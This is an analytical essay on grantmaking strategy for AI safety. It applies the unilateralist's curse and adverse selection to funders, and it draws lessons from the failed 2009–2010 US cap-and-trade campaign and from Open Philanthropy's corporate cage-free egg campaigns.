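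The remaining option is for actors to keep their own opinions but defer in what they do. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or guess how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the risk back to 16 percent. In 1974, American microbiologists deferred to the group by agreeing to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines the following February.

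AI safety funders tried a mild form of voting in 2026. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. According to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the opinions were only advisory, although the company had at first told its evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants.

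The value of a vote depends heavily on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act excludes the people affected and anyone who never acquired the means to act because they thought the action was wrong. The four panel members that agreed to be named are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. None of them is a protest group. They may be good judges of whether a protest would embarrass people like themselves, but a funder needs to know more than that.

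### What it means for a dominant funder

A single funder that chooses a mixed portfolio is still one decision-maker. If Coefficient Giving considers a safety laboratory, a lobbying group and a campaign against OpenAI, it makes one judgment about each, and its chance of wrongly approving a −1 project stays at 16 percent. The curse comes from adding decision-makers, and funding different tactics doesn't add any, so the curse is not a direct argument against one funder diversifying its tactics. If anything, such a funder resembles the tallest person in the rule above, but it also misses 16 percent of good projects, and few others can fund them instead.

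Coefficient Giving may be stricter still, because its staff recommend grants and Moskovitz and Tuna decide whether to pay. If staff and the couple judged each grant independently, they would approve only 2.5 percent of harmful projects, but also only 71 percent of good ones. The couple surely don't examine most grants that closely, but they are more likely to take an interest in controversial ones, which probably include a good share of the outsider grants.

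The curse does apply to what grantees do after they are funded. Suppose a funder supports five campaign groups, and each could stage a stunt the night before an important vote. If the stunt is worth −1 to the field and the groups judge it independently, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. The funder can choose groups with good judgment, but it won't take part in their decisions. Insider groups pose the same problem whenever one of them can commit everyone else, for instance by publicly endorsing a weak safety standard. A funder should ask how much damage each grantee could do to the rest of the field without anyone else's agreement.

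The model's assumption that a project's value doesn't depend on who funds it fits grantmaking badly. The value often does depend on the funder, because a dominant funder's grantees share a reputation. Coefficient Giving could be right to refuse to fund a march and still be glad that somebody else paid for it.

The number of other funders is growing. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, lists 12, of which 10 expect to give about $10 million or more this year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round alone came to $63 million, about twice the mid-2026 estimate for its whole year. The fund also lets around 40 people each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

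A project that needs $50,000 can therefore ask dozens of people and needs only one to agree, so the unilateralist's curse applies. A campaign that needs $20 million a year has very few possible funders, so a refusal by Coefficient Giving is still close to a veto. Blockades cost much less than national advertising campaigns, so a dominant funder's caution does the least to prevent the tactics that worry people most.

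### Projects that other funders turned down

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes what can go wrong when donors choose independently. Linch evaluated applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund for reducing long-term risks, including those from AI. The cases are anonymous, with some details changed and some applications merged.

One academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Linch that it was common there. Another application was full of buzzwords, and the fund's reviewers could not distinguish the proposed work from research that makes AI more capable. One applicant had spent an earlier grant from the fund, produced no results and given no explanation. Linch looked into rumors about another applicant and found enough warning signs about their integrity or character to advise against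 a grant.

Other grantmakers or private donors later paid for many of the projects. Several donors told one of the fund's managers that they had supported a project because they were confident the fund would support it and they could move faster. The fund had already rejected some of those projects.

In a contrasting case, Linch had mild concerns about an applicant's record and started to investigate, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without making the same checks. Linch followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true. The delay and effort had brought no benefit, and refusing the grant would have been a mistake.

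This is a form of adverse selection, in which the options left to a newcomer are worse than they look because better-informed people have already passed them over. Suppose half of all proposals are worth +1 and half −1, and each funder misjudges 16 percent of them. A donor who likes a proposal and knows nothing else should be 84 percent confident that it is good. If the donor learns that an equally careful funder rejected it on the merits, the two opinions cancel out and confidence falls to 50 percent, or to 16 percent after two such rejections.

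A rejection carries this much information only if it was about the merits. Linch writes that a new grantmaker can rarely tell whether others never looked at a project or rejected it for reasons that were good, bad, or irrelevant to the newcomer. Good Ventures declines some grants because of limited bandwidth, which shouldn't deter other donors. Coefficient Giving may well have turned down an outsider group for the same reason, but from outside that group will look the same as one with a dishonest director, because funders rarely publish their reasons. Linch's justifications for not publishing them include confidential information, the time it takes to write them up, and the unfairness of a funder publicly attacking a small applicant.

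Linch's cases show that adverse selection happens, but not how often. Linch, a grantmaker at the fund that rejected these projects, picked them partly because they involved a risk of harm. Even so, most look like wasted money rather than damage to anyone else. Linch says the fund usually rejects projects simply because the expected results don't justify the cost.

### Can the worst grants be as bad as the best are good?

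Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, replied to Linch that such grants resemble early investments in startups. An investor who finds the next Facebook can afford 99 failures, so the priority is not to miss it. Jeff Kaufman answered that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can do much more damage. For example, a grantmaker might fund outreach by someone "combative and unconvincing", or support someone who handles dangerous information carelessly.

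Chen accepted the point in principle but compared two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing, so funding everything does 600 units of net good. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding everything does 1,000 units of net harm, and careful screening matters a great deal. Chen's intuition was that the first set is closer to reality.

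Sah and Stiglitz (1985) had already analyzed the general problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They compared a pair of reviewers who can each approve a project alone with a pair who must both approve it. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, the first pair approves it with probability p(2 − p) and the second with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive for good and bad projects alike, so letting reviewers approve projects alone lets through more of both.

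If two reviewers each approve 84 percent of good projects and 16 percent of bad ones, letting either fund a project alone, rather than requiring both to agree, raises the chance of funding by about 27 percentage points for good and bad projects alike. Independence therefore does better exactly when the total value of the good projects exceeds the total harm from the bad ones. On Chen's first list, the good projects are worth 1,000 units and the bad ones would do 400 units of harm, and independent reviewers achieve 858 units against 698 for reviewers who must agree. On the second list, the totals are 2,000 and 3,000, and reviewers who must agree do better, with 1,340 units against 1,073.

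In an earlier version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) wrote that the conditions favoring independence seemed more plausible. But they were thinking of markets and bureaucracies. A bad protest can hurt people who opposed it, while a product that nobody wants mostly hurts the company that made it.

On both of Chen's lists, a majority vote among five funders would do even better. But voting works only if each funder is more likely than not to recognize a great project, and Chen doubts that they are. His example is Manifold, a company he helped start, which looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for money. Two funders rejected it, but another funded it. If each of five funders had a 30 percent chance of recognizing the 1,000-unit project, at least one would fund it 83 percent of the time, but a majority would only 16 percent of the time.

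Each man seems right about a different kind of grant. Weak safety research usually just goes unread, so a funder can take many chances on research and let others do the same. Kaufman's example, the combative spokesperson, is an outsider tactic, and outsider tactics can harm the whole field. Chen's approach has gained ground since the exchange. *Closing the LTFF* announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promised that its successor would be fast and "tolerant of failure". That fund, too, concentrates on technical research, governance and building the field.

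### What history suggests

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle does poorly when one "backtests" it on history. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought this was wrong, so an imaginary vote among them would have gone against the leak. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), added that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this "embarrassing" for the argument.

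They respond that people may remember the mavericks who turned out right and forget the others. They also suggest that past societies put so much pressure on people not to act independently that the curse did some good by offsetting it. If that pressure still exists, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

David Hornbein's *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that obstacles to unilateral action still exist, including conformity, loyalty to one's group, lawsuits, and the withholding of praise, promotion and funding. In his view, a general principle of conformity would add another, so people who want to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do. His historical examples, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, show little about the average unilateralist, since he chose them because they were heroes. A commenter also objected to such examples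 because the model of the curse assumes that everyone wants the same thing, and Galileo and the Church did not.

But Hornbein's list of obstacles fits AI safety well. When many groups in a field get most of their budget from one funder, that dependence already strongly limits independent action, at least for anything expensive. Bostrom and colleagues also warned in their 2013 draft that a norm of conformity can strengthen already powerful groups by making it easier for them to act together. In a field with a dominant funder, conforming to the views of others will often mean conforming to that funder's views.

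Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Many institutions already make good use of overconfident people. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

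Armstrong was writing about building AI, and it doesn't follow that campaigning about AI is equally dangerous. Courts, police, journalists and voters have long experience of marches and attack ads. They have much less experience of grantees publishing ways around a model's safeguards, so on Armstrong's reasoning a funder should worry more about that. But existing institutions don't protect the field's own reputation, and courts won't repair the damage if one group turns a senator against everybody working on AI safety.

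### Funders who make the same mistakes

The curse came up in a public argument about centralized funding in April 2022. MathiasKB (2022) complained in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* that hundreds of millions of dollars were being given out by about a dozen people who had similar backgrounds, lived in the same places and knew the same people. A second antivirus program adds nothing if it catches the same 90 percent of viruses as the first, but if their failures are unrelated, the two together catch 99 percent.

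Stefan Schubert replied that more funders would also mean more harmful grants. Michael Plant answered that a centralized system also misses good projects, and that it wasn't obvious which loss was larger. Charles He defended the small group of grantmakers by arguing that big grants depend on private knowledge of people, which three to five close colleagues can share much more easily than a hundred strangers. That is a fair argument for large grants to new organizations, but working so closely can also lead a group to share the same blind spots.

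Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make majority voting less effective against it. Suppose half the variance in each funder's error is common to all five. The chance that at least one funds the −1 project drops from 58 to 41 percent, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3 to 11 percent. The chance that all five miss a good project rises from 0.01 to 1.5 percent. If their errors were identical, all three figures would be 16 percent, the same as for a single funder.

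People in the 2022 debate suggested several ways to keep the variety while limiting the harm. One was for a central team to screen out clearly bad projects and let anyone fund the rest. MathiasKB favored trying new methods only in areas where a mistake would not be dangerous. Another commenter proposed keeping the number of grantmakers small but hiring people with different backgrounds, which a dominant funder could do alone.

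Funders can also talk to each other. When Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs a grants program, suggested a private channel for warnings, Linch said that something similar was being developed. Chen thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but too slow for small ones. He had consulted other funders on 2 of Manifund's first 20 or so grants. Another commenter objected that vague doubts about people would spread in private, where those people could not answer them.

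Linch's answer was to pass on evidence that the other funder couldn't easily get, such as findings from an investigation into someone's character or an expert's view of unpublished work, but not the mere fact that an application fell below the bar. The same rule would suit campaign groups. A new donor should hear that an organizer broke an agreement with a previous funder. But if donors hear only that Coefficient Giving found a group too aggressive, and all defer to that opinion, they are no more likely than Coefficient Giving alone to notice that the group's approach works.

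## The American climate bill of 2009–2010 as a bet on insiders

Six large American foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, wanted a common plan for climate change and sponsored California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). Consultants asked more than 150 experts how philanthropy could prevent the most emissions. *Design to Win* called for a legal cap on carbon as its top policy priority, and said that in the United States and Europe a carbon price was no longer a question of "if" but of "when" and "how".

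In 2008, the Hewlett Foundation committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, to help create a foundation called ClimateWorks (*ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*). Major foundations committed to channel a total of more than $1.1 billion through ClimateWorks over five years, according to *Naming the Problem* by the Harvard political scientist Skocpol (2013).

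The biggest environmental groups had already chosen the same policy. In January 2007 the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and several others joined with companies such as Duke Energy to launch the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). Members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to negotiate a bill they could all support. They settled on cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. Congress had used this method against acid rain in 1990, with Republican votes and at a lower cost than expected. According to *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013), the companies took part because they thought a law was coming and wanted to help write it.

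### Where the money went

In *Climate Shift*, the communication scholar Nisbet (2011) examined 1,248 grants, worth $368 million, that nine foundations aligned with the plan made from 2008 to 2010. He estimated that missing records would bring the total above $560 million. Only about a tenth of the $368 million, or $39 million, went directly to work on cap and trade, close to the share that the consultants had recommended for getting carbon policy adopted. Another $18.7 million went to limiting or opposing coal plants. But nearly half of the $368 million went to just 25 organizations, 14 of which were leaders in the push for cap and trade.

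An exact figure for local organizing funding is hard to find, but the accounts agree that it was small. Global Energy Monitor's *Philanthropy and the No-Coal Movement* notes that the 2007 plan proposed coalitions against coal plants without detailing whether grassroots groups were getting any money for this. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018), a later review of climate grants, found that funders had favored "insider" groups that negotiate and compromise over "outsider" groups that organize at the grassroots.

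Supporters of the bill did spend heavily on reaching the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection spent $115 million in 2008 and 2009 by Nisbet's count, and Skocpol's estimate is higher. A coalition called Clean Energy Works sent about 200 field organizers into 28 states, but it started only after the House had voted. Skocpol found that most of the money in both campaigns went to advertising.

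### From the House to the Senate

USCAP published its blueprint in January 2009, days before Barack Obama became president with Democratic majorities in both chambers. In June the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. Eight Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats, many from places that depend on coal or oil, voted against it.

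In the Senate, opponents can block a bill by filibuster, and ending one takes 60 of the 100 votes. In the summer of 2009, protesters from the new Tea Party movement confronted Democrats at public meetings over both the climate bill and Obama's health bill. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, won a special election in Massachusetts, which left the Democrats and their allies with 59 seats. Senators tried a series of compromises on the climate bill. Some included benefits for oil states, which became harder to offer after a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote, because no version had come near 60 votes and no Republican would support any of them.

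### Skocpol's diagnosis

Skocpol grants that the strategy did not look irrational when Obama took office, but she thinks its leaders had overlooked clear warnings. They expected companies to bring Republican votes, as companies had in 1990. Since then, Republicans in Congress had almost stopped voting for environmental bills. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on such votes, and the gap between the parties' averages grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. John McCain, the Republican whom the environmental groups counted on most, had scored below his party's leaders since 2007. By 2010 he and other Republican senators had reason to fear Tea Party challengers in their primaries, and the approval of chief executives did not help them against those challengers.

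The bargain also favored the companies, which could win concessions inside USCAP while their trade associations lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had to defend whatever they had agreed to and had no other plan, so they kept making concessions, such as free permits for polluters.

The public had little part in the effort. Lobbyists worked out the details, and advertisements promised "green jobs" and energy independence without explaining what the bill would do for anyone. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and told families it would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

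So when the talks stalled, nobody outside Washington was ready to push for the climate bill. Skocpol contrasts this with the health bill, which also nearly died after Brown's victory but became law in March 2010. A network of unions and community groups called Health Care for America Now had been organizing in dozens of states since 2008. It cost $47 million over two years, and one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, gave $27 million of that. Its members wanted a government-run insurance plan, but when that became impossible, they dropped the demand and kept pressing Democrats in their home districts to pass the rest of the bill.

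The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one success and one failure, and the two bills differed in important ways. Health reform was an old Democratic priority that the party could pass alone, while everyone knew that a climate bill would lose some Democrats and need Republicans. The Washington insiders whom Skocpol interviewed about the health bill dismissed the network's role. She thinks they were wrong, and she may be right, but this part of her case depends on her judgment of what Congress would have done without the network.

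### Rival explanations

Many environmentalists blamed the recession for the bill's failure. Nisbet partly supports this, noting that public concern about warming peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest in a decade, and fell as unemployment rose. Skocpol answers that concern began to fall in mid-2007, before the recession, and that the health bill passed in the same economy. She also cites a statistical study that found politicians' statements and votes affected public concern much more than the economy did. The recession probably still hurt the climate bill more than the health bill, because the climate bill would have raised energy prices, while the health bill offered people insurance.

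The filibuster is a simpler explanation for the bill's failure. An earlier cap-and-trade bill got 48 votes in 2008, and its supporters said that at least six absent senators would have backed it, for a total of 54. Some senators may have voted for it only because they knew it would fail, but a version of the 2010 bill may well have had majority support and been blocked by the 60-vote rule. That rule mattered so much because the parties had moved apart, so this explanation is more a part of Skocpol's account than a rival to it.

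The fiercest argument was about money. Nisbet wrote that the push for cap and trade "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history", which made it harder to blame the defeat on rich opponents. Romm (2011) called Nisbet's report riddled with errors and argued that its own data showed opponents far outspending environmentalists where it mattered most, in lobbying, advertising and elections. The last row of the table comes from Bartosiewicz and Miley, and the others come from Nisbet.

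| What the figures count | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and energy work by advocacy groups, 2009 | $394M | $259M |
| Lobbying on all issues, including allied companies, 2009 | $229M | $272M |
| Advertising by the main groups, 2009 | $48M | $167M |
| Independent election spending, 2010 | $7M | $73M |
| Lobbying by green groups, and by utilities and the oil and gas industry, 2007–2008 | $35M | $492M |

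None of the rows covers the climate bill alone. The second counts lobbying by USCAP's corporate members on every issue, and much of the opponents' advertising was about health care. The last treats all utilities as opponents, although some belonged to USCAP. Skocpol concluded that Nisbet had considerably overstated the reformers' resources, but that the reformers were still probably better funded than any earlier environmental campaign for a law. Lobbying limits also mattered. Only 19 percent of the environmental groups' climate spending went through 501(c)(4)s, which can lobby without limit, whereas about two-thirds of the opponents' spending was free of such limits.

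Pielke (2011), who had reviewed the report before publication, thought the dispute over totals mattered less than the fact that environmentalists had spent a great deal on a strategy "doomed to fail". Others blamed the policy itself. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) faulted cap and trade for hiding the carbon price. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, the activist Bill McKibben objected that partial reform helps in health care but may not in climate, where a small carbon price would no longer achieve much. If these critics are right, funding more kinds of pressure for the same bill would not have solved the problem.

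### What other grants could have changed

The nine foundations could easily have afforded an outside network as large as the health campaign's, which would have cost between 8 and 13 percent of what they gave in those three years. But they would have had to start building it by 2008. Clean Energy Works started in 2009 with plenty of money and managed only a few events during the summer of Tea Party protests. This supports the earlier point that a funder can't buy an experienced campaign group in the year it needs one.

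It is much less likely that such a network would have won. Even with every Democrat in 2010, the bill would have been one vote short of 60. Ten Senate Democrats had voted against a similar bill in 2003. With the same losses in 2010, supporters would have needed 11 of the 41 Republicans, and only six Republicans had voted yes in 2003. Skocpol's own evidence suggests that Republican senators in 2010 were listening to conservative primary voters, whom a coalition of unions and community groups had little hope of persuading. Groups with standing among conservatives might have done more, but they would have needed years to build support. Experiments on climate protest have tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones, but they can't show what would have happened in the Senate.

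More outsiders could also have made things worse. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and 350.org already disliked USCAP's deals with industry, and after the BP explosion groups on the left turned more strongly against the Senate drafts. Skocpol faults them for never asking whether they should have helped pass a weak law and strengthened it later. The health network she admires was tightly coordinated. Its members signed a detailed common agenda, and those on its steering committee had to commit staff and at least $500,000 in resources. A funder hoping to copy it would need to know in advance which compromises its outsider grantees would accept, so it could not simply fund independent groups and let them disagree.

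The case against a single shared plan is stronger. The foundations funded work on power plants, buildings, factories, cars and forests as well as laws, but they expected the climate bill to support the rest of their program. California Environmental Associates had advised that many mid-priced efficiency improvements did not need philanthropic money, since they would pay for themselves once there was a carbon price. The plan for tropical forests relied on selling credits into carbon markets, and the consultants wanted American climate legislation to recognize those credits. When the Senate gave up, the foundations lost that support along with the bill. Work against coal plants, which didn't depend on 60 senators, was a real hedge, but it got only about 5 percent of the money.

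Uncorrelated bets should prevent this failure, but the nine foundations' bets were correlated because they had all accepted the same forecast. Bartosiewicz and Miley add that the pooled money drew advocacy groups into a "preordained mission" when they might have found solutions of their own. A single dominant funder could produce the same result by using one forecast to judge every grant. It could check for this by listing the assumptions behind each grant and identifying the one that, if false, would ruin the most grants.

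After the defeat, large foundations kept to their old policy roadmap for another five years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities*. *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change* (Gunther 2018) reports that none of 2,509 grants made by 19 foundations between 2011 and 2015 supported promoting nuclear energy or reducing its cost. There are serious arguments against nuclear power, but if the 19 foundations had judged it independently, at least one would probably have made such a grant.

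### The law that passed in 2022

Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. The law is weak evidence for a broader mix of grants, because the foundations' record up to 2015 means that any broadening came late, and we can't tell which of several changes since the earlier bill mattered. Democrats avoided the obstacle that had stopped that bill by using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and they passed the law without any Republican votes. Wind and solar power had also become much cheaper, and activists had built a larger climate movement.

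The law's content is more informative. It had no cap on carbon and relied mainly on tax credits for clean energy, so it gave people and companies money, whereas the 2009 bill would have raised their costs. Nisbet had criticized the 2007 plan for paying little attention to government's role in creating new energy technology, and a separate network of researchers and business leaders was already pressing for public investment in it. If a wider range of grants would have helped in 2009, the most useful addition may have been grants for a second policy rather than for another way to campaign for the cap. Even so, a Republican Congress cut back many of the tax credits in 2025.

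## Open Philanthropy's funding of pressure campaigns against factory farming

Unlike the climate foundations, which mostly paid for negotiation, Open Philanthropy funded confrontation in farm animal welfare almost from the start. Lewis Bollard joined in October 2015 to run the program and recommended its first three grants that December, all to groups publicly pressuring food companies over eggs. This is the closest available comparison for AI safety, because the same grantmaker, with the same main donors, dominates much of both fields. In *AMA* (Tremlett and Bollard, 2024), a public question-and-answer session, Bollard estimated that Open Philanthropy provided about a quarter of all spending on farm animal advocacy, and half to two-thirds of the spending he considered evidence-based.

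### How a cage-free campaign works

In 2016 about 265 million American hens lived in battery cages, which are roughly the size of a microwave oven and typically hold 4 to 11 birds. Campaigners demanded that companies stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date. Bollard's *What would Ruth and Henry do?* traces this style of campaign to Henry Spira, who won the first corporate animal welfare policies after deciding that a century of all-or-nothing demands had failed.

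*Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard, 2017) describes how a campaign starts in private. Advocates spent years getting to know decision-makers at large food companies and ran multi-day sessions to help buyers plan the switch to cage-free eggs. If a company refused, they tried to meet with it again and show it the campaign they were about to launch. Many companies gave in at that point.

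If the company still refused, the advocates went public. They organized petitions, filled its Facebook page with comments, released videos of hens in its supply chain and protested outside its stores. Companies that kept refusing faced advertisements around their headquarters, shareholder resolutions and letters from celebrities such as Brad Pitt. A company could end the campaign by announcing a pledge, sometimes in a joint press release with the group that had been attacking it. Campaigners targeted one industry at a time, so that each company could see its competitors making pledges.

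Then somebody has to check that the company keeps its word. The Humane League, one of the main campaign groups, uses its *2026 Eggsposé* (2026) to publicly call out companies that have missed their own deadlines.

The same groups therefore cooperated with companies and campaigned against them, and the cooperation probably went better because companies knew about the campaigns. Campaigners disagree about how much to rely on this pressure. On the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, a campaigner from Anima International argued that threatening a big campaign can backfire and that most groups should negotiate for longer before they escalate.

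The movement had also tried a bargain much like the one behind the climate bill. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States agreed with the egg producers' trade association to seek a federal law requiring larger cages, and advocates stopped campaigning for state ballot measures. The pork and beef industries lobbied against the law, Congress refused to pass it, and the deal collapsed in 2014. But unlike the climate groups, animal advocates had an alternative ready. They had student activists trained in campus campaigns, 15 years of undercover investigations and a California law about to take effect. By early 2015 they had pledges from Aramark and Sodexo, two of the largest catering companies.

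### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The first grants gave The Humane League, Mercy For Animals and the Humane Society $2.5 million over two years. A grant to a fourth group, Compassion in World Farming USA, brought the American total to $3 million, and seven groups received another $3.8 million in 2016 for campaigns abroad. Later grants were larger. The Humane League received $8.3 million in October 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Humane League — General Support (2022)* (2022), and $10 million in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *The Humane League — General Support (2025)* (2025). Including the grants that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy list for the two years between, The Humane League received $35 million. Part of that money supports the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 groups in 67 countries that run similar campaigns. Anima International received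 a three-year commitment of $13 million.

It is hard to know how much the early grants changed. McDonald's had pledged in September 2015, before any of them, and Bollard conceded in 2017 that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the first pledges. A year earlier, in *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms*, Bollard (2016) had argued that the money mattered. Mercy For Animals had done little on cages except undercover investigations until it began discussing a grant. In January 2016 it launched a campaign against Safeway, which gave in by March, and other grocers followed. Bollard also noted that when advocates turned to other issues after Burger King's pledge in 2012, no other major food company pledged for two years. That is decent evidence that campaigning mattered, but weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy's money did.

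Bollard chose these campaigns because they looked more cost-effective than anything else he knew of, not to balance a portfolio. One lesson he later drew was to "double down on what works", since most of his best grants had expanded a campaign or program that was already succeeding. The case shows that a large funder can fund confrontational campaigns and do well, but a funder that picks the best tactic could have made the same grants without trying to diversify.

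### What the campaigns achieved

By April 2017, more than 200 American companies had made cage-free pledges, including all of the 25 largest grocers. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or 70 percent of the non-organic flock. The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024) reports that companies worldwide had made nearly 2,600 pledges by May 2024. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* reports that by 2025 companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2024.

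That percentage overstates progress. It counts companies, so a small café chain has the same weight as a large supermarket chain, and a commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* asked for a figure based on hens instead. It also leaves out pledges with later deadlines. Bollard said in 2024 that most pledges in the United States and Europe would come due in 2025 and 2026.

Counting hens gives a more modest result. Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the cage-free share of American laying hens at about 48 percent in May 2026. At the start of July, USDA (2026) counted about 127 million non-organic cage-free hens, 56 percent of the number the pledges were supposed to cover.

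Some of those hens are out of cages because of laws. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that ten states have restricted battery cages or the sale of eggs from them, and cautions that a surge in pledges doesn't prove that outreach caused the surge. Sentient Media's *Almost Half of All Eggs in the US Are Cage-Free* partly credits California's Proposition 12, which has pushed farmers in other states to change so they can sell in California. The pledges and the laws probably helped each other, so it is difficult to divide the credit between them.

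### Hens per dollar

In 2016, Bollard guessed that the pledges made by then would spare 125 million hens a year from cages. He assumed that the campaigns had brought this forward by five years, for a total of 625 million hen-years. Groups had spent $2.5 million on recent campaigns, which works out to 250 hen-years per dollar. Including the first year of his own grants, the 2008 California ballot campaign and every undercover investigation of the egg industry ever done in the country raises the cost to $16.5 million and lowers the estimate to 38 hen-years per dollar.

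Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life*, published in 2019, covered all charities' campaigns for hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat) in all countries from 2005 to 2018. The range in its title is the researcher's subjective 90 percent interval and ignores indirect effects, which could be more important. In a comment on *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*, the same researcher described a more detailed estimate, which cannot be published, of 65 years for 2019–2020 and about 2.5 times as many for 2016–2018. A separate forum analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns*, uses much lower figures.

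| Estimate | What it covers | Chicken-years affected per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Bollard, 2016 | American cage-free pledges | 38 to 250 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | All campaigns, 2005–2018 | 9 to 120 |
| Same researcher, unpublished | Chicken reforms, 2016–2018 | about 160 |
| Same researcher, unpublished | Chicken reforms, 2019–2020 | 65 |
| *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns* | Cage-free campaigns | 10.8 |
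| *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns* | Broiler campaigns | 3.0 |

These estimates use different methods, but the fall within the unpublished one is informative because the same person calculated both figures in the same way. Open Philanthropy has judged its marginal opportunity in this field to be about a fifth as cost-effective as the 2019 average. Returns to a successful tactic seem to fall, as Karnofsky expected, though perhaps because campaigners beat the easiest companies first rather than because they had too much money.

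Hens also still suffer during the chicken-years counted as "affected". Bollard's best guess in an earlier *AMA* (Bollard, 2021) was that leaving cages relieves about 40 percent of a hen's suffering, with a range of perhaps 20 to 80 percent. PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) argues that the change has brought only minimal gains and has sometimes made things worse. Direct Action Everywhere, a protest network, had made a similar argument a decade earlier, citing deaths and bad air. Bollard responded with a Dutch review that scored battery cages at 0 out of 10 for welfare and every cage-free system at 5.8 or more. More hens may die in the first years after a farm changes over, but he thought it very unlikely that this outweighs the chance to nest, perch and dust-bathe. The Dutch scores seem to be enough to reject the claim that the gains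 are minimal, but they don't establish how large the gains are.

### A more expensive demand

After its cage-free egg campaigns, the movement asked companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which requires more space for broilers and slower-growing breeds. Many signed, but as far as Bollard knew, most of the American signatories had made no progress on breeds by 2024. Changing breeds is the most expensive part of the commitment because slower-growing birds need more feed, and most of the big American chicken producers would not supply them even when corporate customers asked. Bollard already thought in 2021 that fast progress on cages had led the movement to demand too much.

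European campaigns have done better, and almost all the chicken sold by Danish and Dutch retailers now comes from higher-welfare breeds. Still, the American comparison is useful because both demands involved the same tactics and many of the same groups and companies. The main difference seems to have been how much agreeing to each demand would cost the companies.

### The rest of the portfolio

In 2021, corporate campaigns and the work supporting them received about 40 percent of the program's money. The rest has gone to work such as research on meat substitutes, fish welfare, political advocacy in Europe and movement building in Asia. When asked in 2024 to rank the approaches, Bollard put corporate campaigns first and alternative proteins second. He ranked lawsuits well below them, partly because of his own experience. He said in How I Learned to Love Shrimp's *Lewis Bollard on the strategies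 that win, the traps to avoid* that he had once spent three years on a case against an egg farm and won, after which the farm installed a manure digester and changed nothing else.

Bollard doesn't put all the money into his favorite, however. In the 2024 *AMA* he said that the program supports many projects with much worse short-term cost-effectiveness than cage-free campaigns, to learn from them, to be able to expand them if they work, and "in part for diversification purposes". This is tactical diversification, and he states it more plainly than Berger does in anything he has written about AI. Bollard also wants more trial grants with no expectation of further funding.

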